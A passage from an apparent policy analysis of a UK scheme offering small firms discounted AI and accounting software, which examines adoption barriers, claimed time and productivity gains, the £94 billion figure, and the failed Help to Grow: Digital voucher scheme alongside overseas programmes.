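Cost also came first in Stratton and colleagues' online survey, where 32 per cent of SMEs said they hadn't invested because software was too expensive. But both lists cover digital tools in general, and surveys about AI alone get different answers. Ingham reported that in the government's latest survey, 65 per cent of firms that hadn't adopted AI cited the lack of a clear business case or proven return. Among firms that had adopted it, 67 per cent cited limited skills or understanding. Lack of need and lack of skills were also the top barriers in the survey's first round, *AI Adoption Research*. When the ONS asked what had delayed AI adoption in the previous three months, only 7 to 14 per cent of firms named cost, depending on their size.

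One would expect this if the most popular AI tools have free versions. The ONS found that retailers, hotels and restaurants that use AI rely most often on free software, which a discount can't make cheaper. Spending more doesn't seem to lead to more use, either. In the North East, 62 per cent of SMEs spent over £2,000 on digital and AI tools last year, compared with 53 per cent in London, where regular AI use is three times as common.

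A discount on accounting software is easier to justify, because the software costs real money and has an obvious use. But the discount covers only the subscription, not the days spent moving records and training staff to use the new system.

### Most firms don't get stuck at the till

Stratton and colleagues described how a firm adopts a tool in five stages. The owner works out what the business needs, chooses a product, buys it, sets it up and then keeps using it, though in practice firms often go back and start again. The researchers asked SMEs that used digital technology how hard they had found four of these stages:

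| Stage | Found it difficult |
|---|---|
| Choosing a product | 15% |
| Setting it up | 12% |
| Buying it | 8% |
| Using it from then on | 6% |

A discount mainly helps at the buying stage, which few firms found difficult. Choosing the technology was the hardest part. In 30 longer interviews, owners said this was because they had too much information, little of it about businesses like theirs, and didn't trust suppliers' claims. The percentages of firms reporting difficulty are all low, partly because firms that had given up on technology weren't among those answering.

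Choosing the wrong software can cost a business more than a year's subscription. One farming, forestry or fishing business with 30 staff set out to install a CRM system, then found that it also had to change its existing accounting software because the two wouldn't work together.

The researchers recommended that the government focus on the first two stages by providing plain, impartial information. The accelerator's page lists Intuit, Sage and Xero, but owners still have to work out which one suits their business.

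In other ways the offers fit the Ipsos findings rather well. The researchers thought government could do most for "reluctant adopters", often very small firms that buy technology only when they have to, for example to comply with a new rule. They suggested starting these firms on accounting, payroll and invoicing software, which tax rules are now pushing many of them to use anyway.

More SMEs also wanted to try software before paying (35 per cent) than wanted financial support (31 per cent). Owners said free trials were less practical for accounting software, because a firm has to move its records across before it can judge the product. Sage's ten-month discount is in effect a long, cheap trial, which hesitant owners may value more than the saving.

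### Skills, time and management

Training is the obvious remedy for a lack of skills, but SMEs prefer some kinds to others. When Strand Partners asked what would help them adopt more technology, 57 per cent chose free online tutorials and videos, 46 per cent chose free one-to-one advice, and only 29 per cent chose government-backed training. Google's short courses and Microsoft's coaching are closer to what SMEs asked for than a bootcamp is.

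Courses also take time, which 37 per cent of firms said they lacked. Help with setting up a product, such as Intuit's 45-minute session, saves some of that time. Stratton and colleagues found that the smallest firms were the least likely to get such help. Among those with one to four employees, 26 per cent had received none of the types of support on the researchers' list when they installed their latest technology.

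Adopting AI may depend on good management as well as digital skills. Coyle and colleagues found that how well a firm is organised was more closely associated with its adoption of AI than with its adoption of other technologies. Firms that were good at setting targets were more likely to use AI. This is a correlation, and well-run firms may just be quicker to notice new things. If management is part of the cause, a discount won't address it, and a 20-minute introduction to AI probably won't either. Lloyds's productivity clinics might, depending on what they cover.

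The British Chambers of Commerce wants the government to give smaller firms more help with financial, technical and workforce barriers, according to Business Quarter's *British businesses report productivity gains from AI* (2026), which came out two days after the accelerator's launch.

### Security worries and the wish for proof

BT and Small Business Britain found that 63 per cent of small businesses named data privacy and security as their biggest concerns about using AI. Young reported the result without a sample size, and BT sells broadband with added security, so the exact figure warrants some caution. In the FSB's survey, 92 per cent of small firms had concerns about AI. Security was a common one (39 per cent), but inaccurate answers were the most common (54 per cent).

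Such worries don't always stop firms from using AI, however, and more than half of those in the FSB survey used it. In Enterprise Nation's survey, data protection had held back 50 per cent of the largest SMEs but only 24 per cent of those with one to nine staff. These smaller firms were much more likely to say they didn't trust AI enough to use it (47 per cent, against 27 per cent of the largest). Mastercard's academy and BT's cyber security advice can teach owners to avoid scams and protect customer records, but owners will probably learn whether to trust a chatbot's answers by using one on work they know well enough to check.

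Doubts about the return are harder to deal with. In Enterprise Nation's survey, 55 per cent of SMEs couldn't see how AI was relevant to a business like theirs. Some of them may be right, since a plasterer with a full order book can reasonably ignore it. Any who are wrong won't learn why from a lower price, and a general course may not cover their trade.

Evidence from similar firms might do more to encourage adoption. In the research for BT and Small Business Britain, 48 per cent said they would be more likely to adopt AI or improve their cyber security if they saw other small businesses doing so successfully. The owners whom Stratton and colleagues interviewed also wanted such examples, preferably from firms of their own size and sector. Discounts and standard courses don't provide them, but the department could by publishing what happens to the first cafés and shops that take up the offers,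 including those that cancel.

### Whom owners ask

Some 64 per cent of SMEs would turn to an accountant, bookkeeper or business adviser for advice on technology, the most popular choice for firms of every size. Online searches (56 per cent) and friends, family and other business owners (53 per cent) come next. The accelerator relies on three less popular sources: technology providers (32 per cent), government (22 per cent) and banks (19 per cent).

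Owners' past behaviour doesn't quite match what they say they would do. In a telephone survey of technology users by Stratton and colleagues, only 13 per cent had asked an accountant about their most recent purchase, while 22 per cent had consulted review websites. That purchase could have been anything from video calls to design software, and accountants presumably have more influence when the product is accounting software.

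Several owners interviewed for the Ipsos study trusted the government to be unbiased, which gives it one advantage over the suppliers, although others doubted that officials could keep up with the technology. That trust is most useful to the 13 per cent of SMEs that wouldn't know where to go for advice, but someone, most likely an accountant, first has to tell them about the government's page.

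## How much time or money do these tools save a small firm?

At the launch, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade claimed that basic technology, "from AI to accounting software", could save a small firm up to three and a half weeks a year if the firm used it fully. The figure came from Enterprise Nation, which had published it almost three years earlier, on 12 December 2023.

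The original claim was only that small business owners could regain up to three and a half weeks of working time, according to Enterprise Nation's *Small businesses could get three and a half weeks back* (2023). It came from *Time is money*, a report by Mike Spicer, managing director of PolicyDepartment. When he presented the report, he described the time as a potential gain for "tech-savvy leaders", according to Enterprise Nation's *Tech Hub roundtable* (2023). The saving therefore applied to one person, the boss, whereas the department applied it to the whole firm. This makes no difference for a sole trader, but in a firm of 20 people, three and a half weeks of one person's time is about 0.4 per cent of the year's work.

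The department also seems to have added the examples. In 2023, Enterprise Nation described advances in generative AI as "on the horizon", and small firms told Spicer that AI was one of their priorities for the following year. The tools in the announcement included file sharing, data backup, CRM systems and tills, but not accounting software.

Suppliers paid for the research programme behind *Time is money*, which came out of Tech Hub, Enterprise Nation's advice service for small firms. Enterprise Nation has disclosed that Cisco, Google, Sage and Vodafone fund Tech Hub and that Dell and Square support it. All of them except Vodafone are now in the accelerator. Spicer recommended subsidies for software and, as London Loves Tech reported, a tax relief that would let firms deduct 140 per cent of the first £50,000 they spent on digital services. The sponsors had an interest in a large figure,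 though that doesn't make the figure wrong.

### Did anyone time it?

Enterprise Nation's announcement gives no sample size or method, but an earlier survey offers a good clue. Enterprise Nation and Dropbox's *Breaking the 'Can't Adopt, Won't Adopt' Cycle in UK Tech Use* (2021) polled 901 businesses online in autumn 2021. It asked leaders roughly how much extra time they thought they would personally have to work without any of the listed tools. The average answer was 12.5 hours a month, or 150 hours a year, which is nearly four 40-hour weeks.

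That is very close to the later figure, and both surveys also ask about confidence and keeping up with technology trends. Spicer may well have asked about time in the same way. If so, three and a half weeks is the average of owners' guesses about how much longer their work would take without file sharing or video calls.

The question also measures how much time current users already save, which is different from what the department claimed. Only a firm that had none of the tools could expect the full saving, and few firms are in that position, since 97 per cent of the businesses in the 2021 poll used at least one.

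The estimates also vary widely. Two-thirds of the leaders in 2021 put their saving at three hours a week or less, while a fifth put it at more than five, which raises the average.

### What small firms report now

Three and a half weeks of 40 hours is 140 hours. Spread over 47 working weeks, that is about three hours a week.

In its May 2026 survey, Enterprise Nation asked decision-makers how much time a typical employee saved. Firms using AI most often answered one to two hours a week (34 per cent), followed by three to five hours (29 per cent). For digital tools in general, the most common answer was three to five hours (26 per cent), and around a third of firms gave a higher figure. Three hours a week is therefore a fair reflection of what SMEs believe their technology saves overall, but it is somewhat above the most common answer for AI.

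Very small firms reported larger time savings from AI. Among users with one to nine staff, 26 per cent said it saved five hours or more per employee, compared with 16 per cent of the largest SMEs. One plausible reason is that the person answering the survey in a very small firm also does tasks such as writing emails, while a director of a 200-person firm has to guess how much time other staff save.

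Other estimates of time saved vary widely:

| Source | Who answered or was studied | Tools | Hours saved per person per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise Nation and Dropbox, 2021 | Business leaders, about themselves | File sharing, video calls and similar | 2.9 on average |
| Enterprise Nation, 2023 | Small business leaders | "Basic technology" | About 3 at most |
| Taskforce, citing Microsoft, 2023 | Office workers | Early AI assistants | Up to 1.2 |
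| LSE, 2025 | Workers and executives worldwide | AI | 7.5 on average |
| Enterprise Nation, 2026 | SME decision-makers, about a typical employee | AI | Most often 1 to 2 |
| Enterprise Nation, 2026 | The same people | Digital tools in general | Most often 3 to 5 |

The lowest figure comes from the SME Digital Adoption Taskforce, which wrote in its interim report that digital tools could save SMEs "multiple working weeks annually" and up to 1.2 hours per worker each week, or about one and a half working weeks per worker each year. The Taskforce's source was a Microsoft paper on AI tools for "enterprise information workers", whose work has little in common with that of pub staff.

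The highest estimate of time saved is the equivalent of one workday per week, an average for professionals who use AI. The London School of Economics's *AI boosts productivity by the equivalent of one workday per week* (2025) summarises the survey behind it, which covered nearly 3,000 workers and 240 executives around the world. The researchers valued the time at about £14,000 per employee per year. The time saved is more than twice what most small UK firms report.

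The true savings are probably smaller than the reported ones. People tend to think well of a tool they have chosen or paid for. The reported figures come from adopters, so they leave out firms that tried AI and gave it up. Executives in the international survey by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for only 1.5 hours a week on average. AI could save five hours in that time, for example by drafting a long tender in ten minutes, but such savings can't be common.

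TNW's *AI is saving workers hours a week*, a technology news article about companies in general, argues that most firms lose the saved hours to redoing poor work or fill them with more tasks. In the May 2026 survey, 71 per cent of AI users said AI had saved time on routine tasks, but only 28 per cent said it had helped them create new products or services.

### What an hour is worth

Enterprise Nation and Dropbox valued their 150 hours at £3,400 in wages, or about £22.70 an hour. At that rate, three and a half weeks would be worth nearly £3,200 a year.

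Xero's Grow plan costs £468 a year at full price, before VAT. An owner whose time is worth £22.70 an hour would need to save 21 hours a year to cover that, or less than half an hour a week. Accounting software probably saves that much for someone who now types up invoices by hand, even if it saves far less than the surveys suggest.

The accelerator's discount on Grow is worth roughly ten hours of that owner's time, but a difficult set-up in the first year could easily take longer.

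All this assumes that the owner can turn a saved hour into money, either by selling it to a customer or by paying a bookkeeper for fewer hours. A café owner who finishes the accounts at nine in the evening instead of ten benefits from the free hour, but the café's profit stays the same.

### Seven to 18 per cent more productive?

Sales figures avoid some of the problems with guesses about hours saved. Gareth Thomas, then the small business minister, wrote in his foreword to the SME Digital Adoption Taskforce's final report that the Enterprise Research Centre had shown productivity improvements of "7 to 18 per cent per technology". The centre is a partnership of five universities that studies small firms, largely with public money.

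Thomas's range probably comes from the centre's 2018 report, *State of Small Business Britain*. Its researchers found a strong link between digital technology and sales per employee, as Be the Business noted in *More business leaders believe tech is the answer to productivity puzzle*, but this does not show that adopting the technology improves productivity. Readers may also take "per technology" to mean that the gains can be combined. A firm that adopted four technologies at 7 to 18 per cent each would then be between 31 and 94 per cent more productive, which is unrealistic.

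The centre has since published a study that tests combinations directly. In *Technology Adoption and Productivity*, Liñares-Zegarra and Wilson (2025) used the Longitudinal Small Business Survey, a large official survey that covers many of the same firms each year. They compared each firm's use of six technologies in 2022 with its turnover per worker in 2023, counting working owners as workers. Their statistical models allowed for differences in size, age, industry, location, profitability, ambition to grow and several other factors.

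The models give each technology a coefficient, *β*, on a logarithmic scale. The percentage difference in turnover per worker between users and non-users is *e*^*β* − 1, so a coefficient of 0.167 means about 18 per cent. Converted in this way, the results are:

| Technology used in 2022 | Extra turnover per worker in 2023 | How firm is the result? |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the six | 21–22% | Statistically significant |
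| Business intelligence (software that analyses a firm's own data) | 18–20% | Statistically significant |
| Cloud computing | 17–18% | Statistically significant |
| Computer-aided design | 10–11% | Statistically significant |
| AI, robotics and automation | 8% | Only marginally significant |
| Internet of Things (connected sensors and machines) | No clear difference | Not significant |
| Virtual or augmented reality | No clear difference | Not significant |

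Turnover per worker in the sample was typically about £41,000, so an 8 per cent increase would add about £3,300 in sales per worker and a 17 per cent increase about £7,000. These figures measure sales rather than profit, and turnover per worker can rise a lot without a firm becoming more efficient, for example when a shop starts selling expensive televisions.

Liñares-Zegarra and Wilson found limited evidence that any two technologies worked better together than separately. Some pairs, such as cloud computing and the Internet of Things, did less well than their separate results would suggest, which they put down to overlapping functions or the difficulty of running several systems at once. Most technologies had similar results across kinds of firm, although some gains were smaller in family-owned, women-led and ethnic-minority-led businesses.

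### Would those firms have done better anyway?

Suppose a design agency has loyal clients and healthy margins. It can afford good software and has a manager with time to choose it. The next year, its turnover per worker is well above that of a struggling rival that still uses spreadsheets. The software may have helped, but the agency was already doing better than its rival before buying it.

Liñares-Zegarra and Wilson dealt with part of this problem by measuring technology a year before turnover, because sales in 2023 can't have caused a purchase in 2022. But a firm that was unusually productive in 2023 was probably productive in 2022 as well, and their listed controls don't include the firm's earlier productivity or the quality of its management, which Coyle and colleagues linked to AI adoption. The survey recorded which firms were using a technology in 2022 but not when they had started,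 so the study can't compare firms before and after adoption.

The 17 per cent difference in sales per worker also looks too large to be the effect of the software alone. Only 41 per cent of the SMEs used cloud computing in 2022, and if a cheap subscription raised a typical firm's sales per worker that much, it is hard to see why most owners still didn't have one. Presumably some of the difference comes from the software and some from the kind of firm that buys it, but the study can't separate the two.

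The Taskforce seems to have become more careful between its two reports about crediting innovation for revenue growth. In February 2025 it wrote that small firms that innovated had seen revenues rise by 14.8 per cent "as a result of doing so". In the final report it wrote only that innovative SMEs had "recorded" growth of 14.8 per cent.

Findings from other countries vary, as one would expect with such different technologies. Liñares-Zegarra and Wilson cite two studies. Hwang and Kim found productivity more than 26 per cent higher among Korean manufacturing SMEs that had adopted digital technologies, including AI and robotics. Bettiol and colleagues found a 7 per cent rise among Italian SMEs adopting advanced manufacturing technology. Such firms mostly chose whether to adopt, so the same doubt remains about whether the technology caused the higher productivity.

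A randomised trial removes most of that doubt. Researchers offer a tool to a randomly chosen half of a group of willing firms and compare the two halves a year later. Well-run firms are equally likely to be in either half, so any sizeable difference in sales or hours is probably due to the offer. The three figures that ministers and the Taskforce have relied on most (three and a half weeks, 7 to 18 per cent and £94 billion) don't come from randomised trials.

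### Accounting software and AI

The department's phrase "from AI to accounting software" joins two products with quite different evidence behind them.

Most SMEs already have accounting software, but none of the research above measures its savings separately. The 2021 poll didn't include it, and Liñares-Zegarra and Wilson didn't examine it on its own. Their result for cloud computing is the closest substitute, since Xero, Sage and QuickBooks all sell online subscriptions, but "cloud" also covers email and file storage. The better argument for accounting software is the simple one about half an hour a week, along with tax rules that increasingly require digital records.

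There are more figures for AI, but they are less certain. Most small firms that use AI say it saves time. But the 8 per cent result is for a category that combines AI with robotics and automation, so a bakery with an automated packing line counts the same as a consultant with a chatbot. Only 5.9 per cent of SMEs used anything in the category. The data are also from 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that November. Today's AI tools can do far more, so the result could be much too low for them, or too high for a plumber who has no use for them.

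An earlier study by Brown and colleagues looked at AI alone, using the same survey's 2018 to 2021 waves. Liñares-Zegarra and Wilson report that it found substantial productivity gains among UK SMEs that had adopted AI. The effects were strongest in services and among firms with low productivity, which would be encouraging for the accelerator because it is meant for such firms. Somewhat oddly, the gains look larger in the older data, from a time when AI tools were worse and fewer firms had them. One explanation is that the first small firms to adopt AI were unusual.

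Owners can get a better estimate for their own business than any of these studies provides by timing a regular task, such as writing quotes, for a week without AI and then a week with it. The second week's total should include time spent correcting mistakes.

### The £94 billion claim

The largest number in the debate is in Phil Smith's foreword to the SME Digital Adoption Taskforce's final report, where he wrote that "even a 1% productivity uplift across SMEs could add £94 billion annually to GDP". This can't be right, because the UK's GDP is only about £3 trillion, so a 1 per cent rise in the output of the whole economy would add about £30 billion.

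The mistake seems to have arisen through repeated quotation. The figure comes from Be the Business, a charity that promotes productivity in small firms, which claimed that £94 billion would follow if every small employer "found and maintained an annual 1% improvement over a five-year period". That means five compounding gains of 1 per cent, or 5.1 per cent in all. Further on in its report, the Taskforce writes "one per cent over 5 years", which most readers would take to mean a single gain spread over five years. The foreword omits the five years. Liñares-Zegarra and Wilson repeated the short version in their introduction, citing the Taskforce.

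It also matters whether the £94 billion is a yearly amount or a total for the five years:

| What the claim might mean | SME output it implies |
|---|---|
| One gain of 1% adds £94bn a year | £9.4 trillion |
| Gains of 1% a year for five years add £94bn a year by the end | £1.84 trillion |
| Gains of 1% a year for five years add £94bn in total over the period | £0.62 trillion |

Be the Business probably meant the middle one. Its chief executive, Anthony Impey, who was also on the Taskforce, told FE News that the improvement would add £65,000 a year to the profit of the average small business. Dividing £94 billion by £65,000 gives 1.4 million, which is about the number of UK SMEs that have employees. So the charity apparently treated the £94 billion as an annual sum and counted all of it as profit.

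Even £1.84 trillion looks too high. It is over 60 per cent of GDP, which would leave less than 40 per cent for large companies and the public sector. Be the Business may have started from turnover. When a farm sells milk to a dairy and the dairy sells cheese to a shop, the turnover of all three includes the value of the milk, but GDP includes it only once. SMEs account for just over half of private-sector turnover in official figures, but total turnover is far larger than GDP.

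A more cautious estimate assumes that SMEs produce half of GDP, which is generous. A one-off gain of 1 per cent would then add about £15 billion a year, which is still a large sum but less than a sixth of what Smith claimed. Gains of 1 per cent every year for five years would add about £77 billion a year by the end of that period.

Neither is about technology, however. The £94 billion is a calculation of what higher productivity would be worth, whatever caused it. About one SME in eight, or roughly 700,000 firms, would have to adopt AI and gain 8 per cent to produce even the 1 per cent, assuming that the 8 per cent result holds and the firms are of average size. The department is promising to help tens of thousands.

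## Have similar schemes worked before?

The accelerator's closest precedent in the UK is Help to Grow: Digital, which also cut the price of software for small firms, but the government paid for the discounts. Rishi Sunak, then chancellor, announced it in the March 2021 Budget and hoped more than 100,000 businesses would benefit. It opened on 20 January 2022 with a budget of £296 million and closed to new applicants on 2 February 2023. In total, 830 firms used it to buy software.

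### How the voucher worked

A firm applied on the scheme's website and, if it qualified, received a digital voucher. It then had 30 days to spend the voucher on the supplier's site. The supplier took half off the pre-VAT price for up to 12 months and claimed the money back from the government. A firm could save at most £5,000, and only if it bought software costing at least £10,000 a year.

The launch press release, *Government backs UK entrepreneurs with tech support and software* (2022), set four conditions. A firm had to:

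- appear on the register at Companies House or on the one for mutual societies
- employ between 5 and 249 people
- have traded for more than a year
- be buying the software for the first time

Each firm could have one voucher, for one product. The scheme excluded sole traders who hadn't set up a company and, at first, companies with fewer than five employees. In July 2022 the government lowered the minimum to one employee. ICAEW reported at the time that this almost tripled the number of eligible firms, to as many as 1.2 million, but that was still about a fifth of the country's SMEs.

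At first the vouchers covered only CRM and accounting software. The government added e-commerce software in July 2022, which brought the choice to 37 products from 16 suppliers. Two of those suppliers, Intuit and Sage, are now in the accelerator. The website also had a diagnostic tool to help owners work out what they needed, a product comparison tool, articles and case studies. Officials planned to add one-to-one advice, but the scheme closed before they did.

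### What £19.8 million bought

*Evaluation of Help to Grow* (2023), which the government commissioned from RSM UK Consulting, gives the final count. Firms made 1,507 applications, of which 130 failed the eligibility checks. The other 1,377 led to vouchers, and firms used 830 of them. Those were worth £823,505 in total, or £992 each on average, so most were worth far less than the £5,000 limit.

The whole scheme cost far more than that. Kevin Hollinrake, then the small business minister, told Parliament in 2023 that spending was about £31.4 million, but a letter from Hollinrake (2024), *Help to Grow Digital Correction PQ191588*, lowered the figure to £19.8 million. The scheme was originally planned to cost £2,960 for each firm helped, but it cost about £23,900 for each voucher used, and only 4 per cent of that went on the discounts. The rest presumably went on the website, marketing, checks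 and staff, much of which would have cost about the same with 50,000 users.

Six weeks before the launch, Sarah Munby, the most senior civil servant at the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy, warned of a "significant risk" around the target, which required about a fifth of eligible firms to take part. She approved the scheme anyway in her assessment, *Help to Grow Digital Programme* (2021), partly because she expected it to be clear value for money even if it missed the target. The shortfall was more than 99 per cent, which was probably larger than she had in mind.

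Ministers announced the closure in December 2022, writing in *Final opportunity for businesses to access Help to Grow* (2022) that they could not justify the continued cost because take-up was lower than expected. Lord Leong, then in opposition, asked how many SMEs had taken part in Help to Grow and how much the government had spent. The reply, reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament, gave no cost and a combined figure of over 5,000 businesses for the vouchers and a separate management course. Leong is now one of the two ministers who launched the accelerator.

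### What the evaluators had to work with

RSM UK Consulting had planned to follow the scheme until 2025 and compare its users with similar firms that hadn't taken part. The early closure put an end to that, and the evaluators relied on surveys and interviews instead:

| Source | Responses |
|---|---|
| Survey of applicants | 152 (11% of those asked) |
| Follow-up survey of successful applicants | 106 (9% of those asked) |
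| Interviews with firms that used a voucher | 19 |
| Interviews with firms that received a voucher but didn't use it | 1 |
| Interviews with firms that didn't apply | 11 |
| Interviews with firms on the management course | 8 |
| Interviews with suppliers, advisers, officials and others | 29 |
| Online survey of SMEs in general, May 2022 | 1,003 |

The evaluators didn't try to explain why 547 firms left their vouchers unused, and one interview wouldn't have been enough to do so. They also warned that firms with very good or very bad experiences may have been more willing to talk. Their percentages are therefore rough, but people with different interests in the scheme repeatedly raised the main complaints.

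### Why so few firms applied

Many small firms didn't know about the vouchers. The department had advertised on radio, social media and in print, but applicants most often heard about the scheme from a software supplier (27 per cent of answers). Marketing emails accounted for 17 per cent, recommendations from advisers for 10 per cent and radio for 1 per cent. Most interviewees from the management course, part of the same Help to Grow campaign, said nobody there had pointed them to the vouchers.

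The department also made little use of the people small firms already listen to. Growth hubs, which advise businesses locally in England, did little more than pass on details of the scheme. One adviser told the evaluators that owners may think about such things only once a year, when they talk to their accountant, so a new scheme needs time to become known. The evaluators recommended that any successor involve growth hubs, chambers of commerce and other business groups from the start.

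The scheme was mainly meant to reach owners who knew less about technology, but many of those who did apply already knew what they wanted. Fifteen of 17 users interviewed said they had come for a particular product or type of software. Only about a third of the applicants surveyed had looked at the learning materials, and those who skipped them most often said they already knew the content. Construction firms, which make up 14 per cent of SMEs, used 5 per cent of the vouchers, while information and communication firms used 15 per cent.

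The product range was another problem. Of the applicants surveyed, 63 per cent were satisfied with it, but the survey didn't include firms that had looked at the list and left without applying. None of the suppliers, advisers and officials interviewed thought the choice was wide enough, and some were surprised that the best-known CRM brands were missing.

The entry rules may partly explain the gaps. The guidance for e-commerce suppliers, *Help to Grow*, required a published price, an online checkout with no negotiation, a record of keeping small business customers, and good scores on public review sites. It excluded modules of larger systems. Large software companies often sell through a sales team or as add-ons to a bigger product. Suppliers also had to pass credit checks, sanctions screening and cyber security tests.

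Officials were cautious because fraudsters had exploited the government's Covid support schemes. Several people involved thought they were too cautious. The evaluators had some sympathy with the officials' caution and thought a looser approach would probably have drawn criticism too.

The rule about first-time purchases was badly timed, because many firms had bought a basic package in a hurry during the pandemic and by 2022 wanted a better version of it. The department allowed some upgrades, but firms found them difficult in practice, and a few had to open a new account with a supplier they already used.

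Admitting firms with fewer than five employees increased uptake. They could apply only in roughly the last six months but used 382 vouchers, compared with 448 used by larger firms over the scheme's whole life. Even at this faster pace, the scheme would have needed decades to reach 100,000 firms.

### Would they have bought the software anyway?

In the follow-up survey, 75 per cent of respondents said they wouldn't have bought the software without the voucher. RSM UK Consulting took this as proof that the scheme produced results that wouldn't have happened otherwise, but the survey response isn't enough to prove that.

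Most of the survey's questions about using the software had 84 answers, from about a tenth of the firms that used a voucher. These firms chose whether to reply, so they weren't a random sample, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. To answer the question, owners also had to imagine what they would have done without a discount they had already received, and people given money tend to say it made a difference.

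"Wouldn't have bought it" could also mean that an owner would never have bought any software, would have bought a cheaper product, or would have bought the same one six months later. Five of the 19 users interviewed said the scheme had helped them choose sooner, and others said the saving had let them buy earlier. Bringing a purchase forward has some value, but much less than creating a new user.

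Other answers in the same evaluation suggest that a fair number of firms didn't need the discount. Six of the 17 users who discussed it in interviews would have bought the product anyway, and 30 of the 152 applicants surveyed said they had applied to get a discount on technology they already planned to buy. These answers don't contradict the 75 per cent figure, since 17 users is too small a group for that. But most users had a product in mind before they applied, which makes it harder to believe that three-quarters of them would have gone without it.

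At the other extreme, Computing's *Why did 'Help to Grow Digital' fail?* suggests that the scheme probably just paid 830 companies to do what they were going to do anyway. Nobody can rule that out, because the comparison with similar firms never took place. If the 75 per cent is right, the scheme produced about 620 extra purchases at a cost of nearly £32,000 each.

Of the firms that got the software, 60 per cent reported saving time, 35 per cent reported higher sales and 73 per cent saw no change in unit costs. When ministers launched the scheme, they said that CRM users were on average 18 per cent more productive and that accounting software raised sales per employee by 11.8 per cent over three years. They later gave a figure of 7.5 per cent for e-commerce. The evaluation couldn't test any of these figures, which look very much like the "7 to 18 per cent per technology" that Gareth Thomas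 quoted in 2025.

### How the accelerator compares

| | Help to Grow: Digital | The accelerator | Is the old fault still there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for the discounts | Taxpayers | Suppliers | No |
| Discount | 50% for up to 12 months, up to £5,000 | 50% to 95%, mostly for 6 to 12 months | Full price still follows |
| Discounted products | CRM, accounting and e-commerce software | Accounting software, broadband, AI Receptionist | Yes, the range is narrow |
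| Checks on products | Security, finances, reviews, customer retention | None announced | No, but the assurance has gone too |
| Who may apply | Registered firms with at least 5 staff, later 1 | Each supplier decides; several offers suit sole traders | Mostly gone |
| Offers per firm | One | No overall limit | No |
| How firms hear of it | National advertising, suppliers | Campaign page, festival, suppliers, business networks | Partly |
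| Help with choosing | Diagnostic and comparison tools | A list of offers | Worse than before |
| One-to-one help | Planned but never launched | From some suppliers | Partly gone |

The accelerator saves the government money mainly because it doesn't need a voucher system, with an application site, checks and a process for repaying suppliers. Suppliers also now pay for the discounts, but discounts made up only 4 per cent of the cost of Help to Grow: Digital. If few firms take up the accelerator's offers, the government will have wasted far less money than it did on that scheme.

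Some customers get about the same deal as last time. In 2022 Sage's cheapest plan on the scheme cost £12 a month, with the first six months free. If the voucher then halved the price for the rest of the year, the customer saved the equivalent of nine months' fees, and the government paid for three of those months. A Sage customer in the accelerator also saves nine months' fees, but Sage funds the whole discount.

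Few firms, however, spent their vouchers on the kind of software that the accelerator discounts most heavily:

| Software | Share of vouchers used | Average voucher | Share of voucher money |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRM | 53% | £1,346 | 71% |
| E-commerce | 24% | £1,112 | 27% |
| Accounting | 23% | £58 | 1% |

An owner buying accounting software will usually save more through the accelerator than the average accounting voucher was worth. But the accelerator has no stated discount on CRM or e-commerce software, where the vouchers saved firms substantial amounts, particularly larger firms. Firms with 50 or more staff saved over £3,400 on average, whereas the biggest saving on any Sage or Xero plan in the accelerator is £531.

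The accelerator should be easier to publicise than the last scheme. Suppliers were the best source of applicants then, even though one person involved thought strict branding rules had made it harder for them to promote the scheme. This time there are 17 suppliers, including well-known firms such as Google and Microsoft, and they can advertise their own offers. Xero has set up a "Backing Your Business" page on its website, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. But suppliers mostly talk to their existing customers, who may not qualify for new-customer discounts, and nobody is paid to find businesses that have never used any of the suppliers.

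The accelerator also lacks a useful feature of the old scheme, a website that compared products from different suppliers. Of the 45 or so applicants who rated the comparison tool, 73 per cent were satisfied with it. Suppliers were less keen, and one complained that it compared "apples with oranges". But one user told the evaluators that they would never have chosen a CRM product called Capsule without seeing it on the list. Capsule comes from a small software company in Manchester, which took more vouchers than any other supplier, including Intuit and Sage. Vouchers took the same percentage off any approved product, so a little-known supplier could compete. In the accelerator, suppliers have to fund their own discounts, which favours large companies.

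The evaluators' strongest recommendation was that any successor include one-to-one help. The accelerator offers some, such as Microsoft's coaching and Intuit's set-up session. But the people giving that help work for companies selling products, so they are unlikely to recommend a rival's product or advise an owner to keep using a spreadsheet.

### Singapore, New Zealand and Canada

British reports most often cite Singapore's SMEs Go Digital as the example to follow. Between its start in 2017 and March 2022, more than 80,000 firms used it, about 27 per cent of the country's SMEs. RSM UK Consulting put its funding at over S$500 million, or roughly S$6,000 per firm. Grants covered up to 70 per cent of the cost of approved products, or 80 per cent in food and retail, with a limit of S$30,000. Firms could receive several grants and choose from a much longer list of suppliers than the UK scheme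 offers. They could also use consultants, a step-by-step plan for their industry and an online adviser, which was the model for the Taskforce's "CTO as a service".

Take-up was far better than in Britain, but the programme's effect is less certain. According to the SME Digital Adoption Taskforce, small firms in retail and food services became 25 to 30 per cent more productive after adopting digital tools. The comparison is with the same firms' earlier performance, not with similar firms that went without the tools, and the programme grew quickly during a pandemic that pushed shops and restaurants online anyway. AI use among Singapore's businesses rose from 4.3 per cent in 2023 to 23.5 per cent in 2025, according to Tech Edition's *Singapore expands SME AI and cybersecurity support under Digital Enterprise Blueprint*. AI use also rose steeply in Britain over the same period, without a programme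 on that scale.

New Zealand's scheme focused more on teaching. Digital Boost, which began in late 2020 with NZ$20 million, gave small firms free access to more than 350 short videos, along with workshops, mentoring and tools for checking their websites. By August 2022, 32,000 businesses had registered, and 79 per cent of users would recommend it. The SME Digital Adoption Taskforce also reported that 39 per cent of weekly users had seen their earnings rise, compared with 8 per cent of infrequent users. The videos may have helped, but owners of growing businesses may also have had more reason to watch them.

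For AI, New Zealand has moved towards individual advice. Its AI Advisory Pilot started in January 2026 with NZ$765,000 for at least 51 firms, according to Scoop's *New Pilot Helps Small Businesses Harness AI*. An adviser first works out where AI could be useful, and the government then shares the cost of a plan and of putting it into practice, up to NZ$15,000 per firm. About 150 firms had joined by September, when ministers added 120 places and extended the pilot to June 2027, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Government extends AI support for small businesses* (2026). The minister called the feedback encouraging, but that is not a measurement of the pilot's results.

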